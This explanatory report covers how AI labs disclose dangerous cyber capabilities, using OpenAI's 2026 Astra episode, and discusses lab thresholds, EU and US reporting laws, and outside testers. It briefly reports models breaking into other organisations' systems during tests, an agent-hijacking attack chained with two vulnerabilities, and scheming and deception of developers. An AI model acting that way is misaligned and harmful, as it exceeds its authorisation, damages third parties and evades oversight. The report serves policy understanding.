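# How AI labs share tests, vulnerabilities and defensive methods with outside testers and governments when a model may be dangerously good at hacking

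## What a critical cyber capability is and who is called in

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for the ability to break into computer systems. A model with that ability can find weak points in software, which can help both intruders and the people who fix the software. When tests suggest that a new model could break into well-protected systems on its own, the company has to decide whom to tell, who may test the model and under what security, and what to share with those who defend computers.

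On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the top cyber level on its own scale, in an unreleased model named Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and the judgement of experts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI described the assessment as preliminary and continued testing, so it had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

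Most of the steps OpenAI listed were internal. For instance, it paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it began to monitor every use in which the model acts through tools. The two steps that involved outsiders were promises to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test what Astra could do, and to give outside testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier tests. OpenAI made the second promise because, weeks earlier, other OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside testers who run a strong model face the same risk.

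OpenAI made both promises without naming any of the bodies, giving dates or saying what would change if an outside test had a bad result. Help Net Security took the first promise to mean testing before deployment, which is the natural reading, but OpenAI's sentence doesn't set that deadline.

### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent. For example, a photo viewer might reserve memory for a file name of 200 characters but never check the length, so a longer name overwrites memory that the program uses for something else. As long as the people responsible for the viewer don't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control, such as a file name whose extra characters make the viewer run commands chosen by an attacker.

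An intruder often needs more than one exploit to take control of a modern system. A web browser, for example, runs pages in a sandbox, a walled-off area with few rights over the rest of the computer. After exploiting a flaw in the browser, an intruder needs another vulnerability to get out of the sandbox and perhaps one more to take full control. Such a sequence is called an exploit chain. A hardened target is a system with its full protective settings switched on, unlike a simplified version set up for a test.

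In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or organisation that looks after the software. The maintainer adds the length check and sends out an update, which protects only those who install it. The finder publishes the details only after the fix or an agreed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, allows 90 days. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, will allow 30 days for the most serious flaws it reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

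AI models now start this sequence for many vulnerabilities at once. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (Mehraj, Reuters, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, classified them as high severity and has begun to release fixes.

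Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls that limit what users can get from a model. Because safeguards also hide what the model can do, testers may work with a helpful-only model, a version the lab trained without refusals. They run it inside a test environment, which consists of the computers, network limits and monitoring around the model. A model takes an out-of-scope action when it acts against a system or person it was not authorised to touch in the test, as happened at Hugging Face.

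### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for spotting capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical, and a model reaches a level by meeting either of that level's two conditions.

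| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits, at all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems in real use, without human intervention |
| Running attacks | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack, start to finish, against hardened targets, from a high-level goal alone |
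| OpenAI's concern | More and larger attacks of known kinds | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| When safeguards are due | Before release, and before large-scale internal use | During development, whatever the release plans |

A High model does much of the labour of hacking, and a Critical model also does the scarce work of inventing ways into well-protected systems. OpenAI reasons that operations built on new zero-days are the most serious because they are rare and defenders cannot predict them.

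The level describes what the model can do with suitable tools and access, not what an ordinary customer can get out of the finished product. A lab can therefore call a model Critical and release it two days later without contradicting itself, provided the safeguards hold. An outsider who wants to check the lab's case has to examine both the capability and the safeguards, but in August OpenAI promised outside tests of the capability only.

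The threshold also leaves room for judgement, above all in the word "many". OpenAI decided in September that Astra was Critical. As evidence, *Path to Astra* (2026) cites benchmark results and the complete exploit chains the model built against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The exploit chains are strong evidence that Astra can break into difficult targets, but weaker evidence that it can break into many critical systems, which OpenAI inferred from those two targets.

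The strictest clause for the Critical level, in the April 2025 version of the framework, committed OpenAI to halting further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a narrower step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, but smaller training runs and some Astra work continued under tighter controls. Whether this honoured the clause depends on whether the controls OpenAI wrote that month count as the specification the clause required. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite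 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

### Cyber thresholds at Google and Anthropic

Google, which includes the lab Google DeepMind, has a single cyber level. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google lists this level under "Critical Capability Levels", but it is based on how much a model adds to the damage attackers do, while OpenAI's Critical level is based on what the model can do alone. As worded, Google's level seems closer to OpenAI's High.

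Google also sets alert thresholds, which flag a model that may reach the level before its next full assessment. They serve roughly the same purpose as OpenAI's August warning, but Google responds first with a further assessment, which may involve outside experts, rather than a public announcement. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires them during development. Google recommends only moderate security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to soften the effect of a theft, and believes stronger protection would hinder innovation too much.

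Anthropic has no counterpart to either level. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development, but not cyber. The threshold changes listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) concern AI research and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic does restrict the cyber use of its models, including the Mythos models it has given to selected defenders, but through access rules and without a declared level. A government that hears from all of these labs therefore cannot compare their ratings directly, and has to compare test results or run its own tests.

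### Who takes part

The lab trains the model, runs the first tests and controls who else may use it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders can advise but have no vote. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to drawing on feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, the US government and the European Commission, among others.

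An outside tester is any organisation, other than the lab itself, that tests the model. Some are parts of governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated frontier systems, the most advanced of their time, since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other testers are private companies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how one of them, Irregular, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra on three sets of offensive tasks. Nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, also test models and sometimes review a lab's own evidence.

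Cyber agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warn organisations about attacks and help coordinate the response when a flaw affects many of them.

Software maintainers receive reports of new vulnerabilities and write official fixes. Some are companies with large security teams, while others are volunteers who look after a program in their spare time and would find a sudden influx of AI-found flaws much harder to handle. Defenders protect computers in use, at a hospital, a bank or a power company, by installing fixes and watching for intruders. These roles can overlap, as at Google, which trains frontier models, maintains the Chrome browser and employs Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days.

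### From warning to release

In December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. It released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. Critical followed about seven months later:

- 7 August 2026: OpenAI warns that it cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra.
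- 18 August: OpenAI describes its training pause and stricter controls.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarts the large training run that it had held back.
- 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.
- 3 September: OpenAI begins the release, under the name GPT-6 Astra, and publishes its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model.

The warning came 27 days before the release, while outside findings could still change whether Astra was released, when, and with what safeguards. Testers who started after the warning probably had less time than that to work, because they first needed access and a secure place to run the model. On 18 August OpenAI itself was still moving Astra workloads into environments that met its new requirements. Anyone who waited for the formal designation had two days before the release. Testers whom OpenAI had let in before the public warning would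 have had more time.

Some decisions were still open after the launch. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme named Daybreak Blue, so a finding in mid-September could still affect who received them. OpenAI (2026) also amended the system card, the document in which it reports a model's safety tests, on 22 and 29 September. It was more cautious with its next Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber. Mehraj reported that only a small group of vetted customers received the model when OpenAI released it on 5 November.

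### Four meanings of sharing

When a lab announces that it is sharing its work on a dangerous model, it may mean any of four things, each of which calls for different recipients and precautions.

Model access means letting somebody else run the model. Testers need it before release. After release, labs offer vetted defenders a version with fewer cyber restrictions than the public one, which is called trusted access. What defenders can do with it depends on the safeguards that remain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran one model 50 times on simulated cyber operations. With the public safeguards, the filters blocked every run at the first prompt. Four runs succeeded under the lowest tier of trusted access, and 34 succeeded under the middle tier. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most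 powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

Test findings are what a tester learns about the model, including scores, methods, failures and weaknesses in the safeguards. A percentage score can be harmless, but a reader could use a full record of how a model got into a hardened system to repeat the attack. Specialists call such a record an information hazard, meaning information that could help someone cause harm if it spread.

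Vulnerabilities are flaws in other people's software that are found while the model is working. They concern the software's maintainer first, and until a fix exists, each additional person who knows about them adds risk. While OpenAI was testing how well Astra could write exploits, the model found and used two zero-days. OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers at the start of September.

Defence workflows are repeatable procedures for using a model to find, confirm, fix or detect security problems. For example, a hospital's security team might have a model search its code, confirm each suspected flaw on an isolated copy and test the repair before installing it. Because these procedures don't name unpatched flaws, they can usually be shared more widely than the other three. Speed also matters if, as OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, defenders have only a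 brief advantage before attackers obtain similar models.

In August 2026, OpenAI promised to give outside testers access to models and offered the security controls needed to use that access safely. It made no commitment at the time about who would see the testers' findings or how it would handle any vulnerabilities found during testing.

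## When a lab must tell a government, and when it chooses to

OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, but no law in force that day required it to report such a finding immediately. Laws on frontier AI mostly require a report after an accident or a document when the model goes on sale. What officials learn between the first worrying test and the release therefore depends largely on what the lab chooses to tell them.

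### Choosing the moment

A lab can notify a government at the first sign of a new capability, when it can no longer rule out that the model has reached a threshold, once it has confirmed the threshold, or at release. It must also choose whether to give notice privately or publicly. Much of the risk in telling early comes from publicity, because a public warning lets attackers know what will soon be possible and shows competitors what the lab has built. A confidential call to a government testing institute avoids both problems unless somebody leaks it.

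The first sign that a model may be dangerously good at hacking is often a test score. A government that is told then has the most time to find staff and set up secure computers, but early scores can mislead. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model writes exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. If a lab reported every striking score before doing such a check, it would send officials many false alarms, and they might stop paying attention.

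OpenAI warned the government at the next point, when it could not rule out the Critical level. This standard requires less proof than showing that the model is Critical, because the lab only has to show that its tests no longer rule that level out. The model may turn out to be below Critical, but outsiders gain time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes outside assessments in which access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. OpenAI released Astra only 18 weekdays after its warning, so even a tester who got access at once would have had less time than the longest assessments take.

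An early warning can also cost the lab money. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Customers and investors could see this as a delay, or just as easily as an advertisement, because the warning implied that the model was unusually capable. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much a lab gives up by speaking early.

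If the lab waits until it has confirmed that a model has crossed the threshold, officials get firmer evidence and fewer false alarms, but in Astra's case only two days' notice. A lab that owes notice only after confirmation also has a reason to keep testing and put off the decision.

A lab that waits until release to tell a government about a model protects its trade secrets for longest. By then it is too late for outside testers to influence the release, but the notice can still help cyber agencies prepare for capabilities attackers may soon have. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes how OpenAI demonstrated a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at an event in Washington on 21 April 2026. The audience was officials from across the federal government, most of them in charge of day-to-day cyber work. OpenAI was also starting to brief the Five Eyes,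 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The best compromise is probably for a lab to notify the government privately as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold for dangerous cyber capability, then make a public statement once testers have started work. OpenAI went public at once, giving the news to Axios first, before its promised tests with government agencies had begun. The public statement was still useful because it also reached software maintainers and defenders whom no government would have thought to contact.

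### The European Union

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the legal criterion, or of learning that it will. The criterion is "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Because this threshold is based on the size of the training run, a lab can have to notify the Commission before anything has gone wrong and long before anyone tests the model for hacking. The notice need not mention hacking.

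Article 55 requires the same providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so finding that a model has a certain capability does not count as a serious incident on its own.

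The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Its Safety and Security chapter lists cyber offence among the risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The chapter sets deadlines for the first report of an incident in which a signatory's model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
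- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Signatories to the Code report capability findings to the AI Office more slowly, in a model report that contains their tests, results and reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They normally have to provide it by the time they put the model on the EU market. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means.

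The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026, five days before the Astra warning. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, so a public warning may lead to official questions even if it wasn't a legal notice.

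### California

Of the American state laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI issued its warning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. That threshold for harm is much lower than the one in OpenAI's framework. One way a model can create this risk is by carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which fits a model rated Critical under OpenAI's framework better than one rated High.

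A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
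- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of the model that causes death or injury;
- deception by the model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Of the four cases, only the deception case requires no actual harm. A finding that a model can break into a hardened browser fits none of them. A model breaking into another company's servers during a test might not fit any of them either, if nobody was injured, the damage was modest and the model had not deceived its developer.

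A less prominent clause of SB 53 comes closer to covering a capability finding. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule they set. If OpenAI had assessed the risk of using Astra internally, it had to include that assessment in its next summary. On the three-month schedule, a finding made the day after one filing could wait until the next, when Astra would have been out for about two months. The law expressly lets the office pass incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't mention these summaries.

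Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys a model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a lab can bring in testers early without having to publish anything at that point.

SB 53 also makes some of a lab's own promises enforceable. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to a million dollars per violation. OpenAI probably would not have broken the rule on misleading statements by keeping quiet about Astra in August,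 but it could have broken it by assuring the public that its models were nowhere near Critical.

An employee can bring a finding to the government sooner, without waiting for an incident. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

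### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's for a similar trigger. Finding that a model has a dangerous capability does not by itself start the 72 hours. The state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and penalties can reach one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones.

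Illinois copied much of this in SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its definition of a critical safety incident, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, likewise counts a theft of weights only if death or injury results. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this period starts once the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident occurred. A developer therefore cannot wait until it finishes investigating. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

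Illinois will also receive regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). It goes further than California by requiring a yearly independent audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated, and state officials receive a redacted copy. An audit could reveal that a lab had ignored a warning sign, though perhaps a year later. The duty to publish a safety framework begins only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state can seek civil penalties, but private citizens cannot sue.

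The federal government once imposed a broader duty on labs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department their safety test results, whether or not an incident had occurred. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the federal government has since relied on voluntary arrangements, including the testing agreements that labs sign with CAISI.

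### What the labs have promised

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, "as appropriate". Under that wording, each company can decide when to share.

Google has stated in its framework since 2025 that it aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This is weaker than a promise to share, and it would not apply to a model that reaches the critical level but has good safeguards.

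Anthropic made a firmer promise in version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the standard level of protection at the time. But the current version has no cyber threshold, so a purely cyber finding would not trigger such a notice. Anthropic has still briefed officials voluntarily. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that in May 2026 the company gave members of a House committee a live demonstration of Mythos, one of the first for Congress.

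OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets no deadline for telling a government that a model has reached one of the framework's levels. OpenAI therefore chose at the time to make the August statement, even though it presented the slowdown in development as something the framework required.

On 29 September, after Astra's release, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI that has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these measures requires a company to tell the government what it learns about a model's capabilities.

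### Legal protection for sharing

A company that tells the government about a security problem takes some legal risks. A customer might sue over the disclosure, a competitor might obtain the details through a public-records request, or a court might decide that the company had given up its trade secrets. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that share voluntarily. (It has the same initials as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is a separate thing.)

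Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections. Companies can exchange cybersecurity information with each other without antitrust liability. The information they share is exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. The law also limits how federal agencies can use the information.

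The Act will expire after 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035. The Senate's own defence bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46.

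Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published in mid-November, called the defence bill's future uncertain. A lab planning to share material in 2027 cannot yet count on the Act's protection.

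Nor does the Act protect everything a lab might want to share. It applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". By the Act's definitions, an indicator can be a vulnerability or a method of exploiting one, and a defensive measure is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat. For Astra, this probably means:

- the two zero-days that the model found during testing are covered, as are the exploits it built from them;
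- a defence workflow is often covered, if it deals with a known or suspected threat or flaw;
- a benchmark score, or the statement that Astra might be Critical, is probably not covered, because it describes a model and identifies no particular threat or flaw.

The House bill would add a definition of AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity, but neither change, as MeriTalk describes them, would clearly extend the Act to cover a lab's rating of its own model. The Act also doesn't protect companies when they share information with foreign governments, so an American lab that sends a vulnerability to UK AISI has to rely on its contract with the institute for protection.

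Companies and agencies are to use Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse, to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly. Federal News Network quotes industry groups as saying that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, a view the groups attributed to the administration.

Antitrust law still applies to sharing that the Act does not cover. It mainly matters when labs talk to each other, since a lab that reports to a government is not making an agreement with a competitor. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, so two labs that share information about an attack run little risk. They would run a greater risk if they agreed to hold back their models until both had passed certain tests, because the agreement would limit what customers could buy.

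In California, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, and Illinois has amended its freedom of information law for the same purpose. If a lab briefs a federal agency on something the 2015 Act doesn't cover, it can still invoke the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. Secrecy makes labs more willing to share, but the public has to rely on officials to notice when a report is late or lacks detail. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of incidents.

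### The Astra finding under each regime

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the finding OpenAI announced on 7 August, assuming no accident had resulted from it.

| Regime | Status on 7 August 2026 | What the finding required at once | What was due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since 2 August | Nothing; the separate notice based on training size was probably due earlier | A report if a serious incident followed |
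| EU Code of Practice | Applied to OpenAI as a signatory | Nothing | A model report to the AI Office by the EU release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing | Any internal-use risk assessment in the next periodic summary; a public risk summary by 3 September |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Not yet in effect | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | In force, and enforceable through SB 53 | No notice to a government | Critical-level safeguards during development, once OpenAI confirmed the level |
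| White House accord | Not yet signed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Information Sharing Act of 2015 | In force | Nothing; all sharing under it is voluntary | Nothing |

The result would be much the same if a lab found a dangerous capability in early 2027. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline for reporting an accident, but neither will require labs to report a dangerous capability as soon as they find it.

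A legislature could close the gap by requiring a lab to give notice within, say, three days when it can't rule out that a model has reached the lab's own highest cyber level. But labs with the clearest thresholds would bear the most burden under this rule. OpenAI would have owed a notice in August, while Anthropic, which has no cyber level, would owe nothing for an equally capable model. Labs would also have a reason to make their thresholds vaguer. A common definition of the capability, or a list of tests that triggers a report at a given score, would avoid the problem, but the EU and the states have adopted neither for hacking.

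### Whether labs can police themselves

Because the early notice is voluntary, it is only as reliable as the lab that gives it. In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, Muncaster (2026) quotes John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, who said the labs had spent more than a year telling everyone else that safeguards were needed without putting them in place themselves. Strand called for outside oversight, arguing that "we cannot simply assume they're going to do the right thing on their own".

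Recent events supported his argument. In the weeks before the Astra warning, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Most of the experts in Muncaster's article nevertheless welcomed OpenAI's restrictions. Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security Technology, objected on different grounds, saying that attackers already use openly available models with their refusals removed, so a lab that voluntarily limits access mainly hinders legitimate customers. His objection is to restricting the model and doesn't apply to telling a government about it.

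OpenAI replies that its rules worked. It wrote them in 2023, before any model came near these levels. When Astra did, OpenAI announced the problem, paused work and delayed parts of the release. In September it wrote that safety requires "a willingness to slow down" when protections are not sufficient. It also published its tests of the new safeguards, in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

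The reply shows that a lab can act against its short-term commercial interest, at least for a few weeks. It doesn't answer Strand's main point, because OpenAI ran the tests, decided what they meant and chose when to tell the public. If OpenAI had reached a more comfortable conclusion on the night of 6 August, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing before the release.

Outside checks mostly apply after something has gone wrong. California's Attorney General can sue a lab that breaks its own framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size. In November 2026, House Republicans proposed a national board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would start work only after an incident and could not regulate or enforce rules.

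The European Commission has the strongest power to intervene before anyone is harmed. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. To use that power before the release of a model like Astra, the Commission would have to know what the model could do, and in August 2026 it depended on OpenAI for that information.

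## Choosing outside testers and setting their access

A lab that promises outside tests still has to choose the testers and decide how much of the model they see, how long they have and what they may publish. These choices affect how likely the testers are to contradict the lab. A tester who gets three days with the public version of a model will probably find little that the lab missed.

### What each kind of tester can do

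Staff with security clearances at government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI can compare a model's methods with classified intelligence on real attackers, and can give cyber agencies results that are too sensitive to publish. A lab that ignores the institutes' findings also risks a legal response from the government later. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CAISI has concentrated on national security since the US government changed its mandate in 2025.

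CAISI also combines expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents, which few testing teams have together. In 2025 its staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two unknown vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which takes over an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computers the agent was using. Conventional security testers with no knowledge of AI agents might have stopped after deciding the flaws were useless.

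Cyber agencies deal with real break-ins, so they can tell a lab whether a simulated hospital network resembles the ones criminals attack, and which systems it would be most damaging for a model to break into. They are probably more useful as advisers than as testers, because a good test also needs people who know how to get the best performance out of a model.

Private firms can specialise in one kind of test and build it faster than most public bodies. Irregular, for example, concentrates on cybersecurity. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the firm, under its old name, Pattern Labs, among the outside testers it had used, along with METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes. OpenAI said it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Testers can use an early version to prepare their tools, but they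 have to repeat the important tests on the final model, which may be more capable.

Nonprofits often examine how a model behaves and whether the lab's reasoning holds. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, checking the company's argument as well as its model. METR can also compare labs, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That access included the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

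If a lab suspects that a model has a Critical cyber capability, it should probably have a government institute and a specialist firm test the model's hacking ability separately. A nonprofit could then check whether the model was hiding what it could do, and whether the lab drew reasonable conclusions from the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. For the assessments to do this, at least one tester has to use its own methods, because rerunning only the lab's tests would reproduce any mistakes in them.

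Most governments are left out of this work. The two government partnerships OpenAI described in 2025 were with the United States and Britain. Hospitals and banks in other countries run much of the same software, but unless those countries have their own agreements, they depend on what the labs and the two institutes choose to share. Accidents can still harm them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the accidents disclosed after the summer of 2026 included the hacking of an Australian government website.

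### Money, staff and continued access

A tester that needs a lab's money has a reason to avoid upsetting the lab, and even one that takes no money needs the lab to invite it back for the next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between labs and evaluators, who work without uniform rules.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, illustrates the problem of money. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it believes that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool. On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make such evaluators independent. They wrote that an evaluator should not:

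- belong to a frontier AI company or be governed by one;
- do other significant business with one;
- accept payment that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's own criteria also require evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. Accenture does not meet the funding criterion either.

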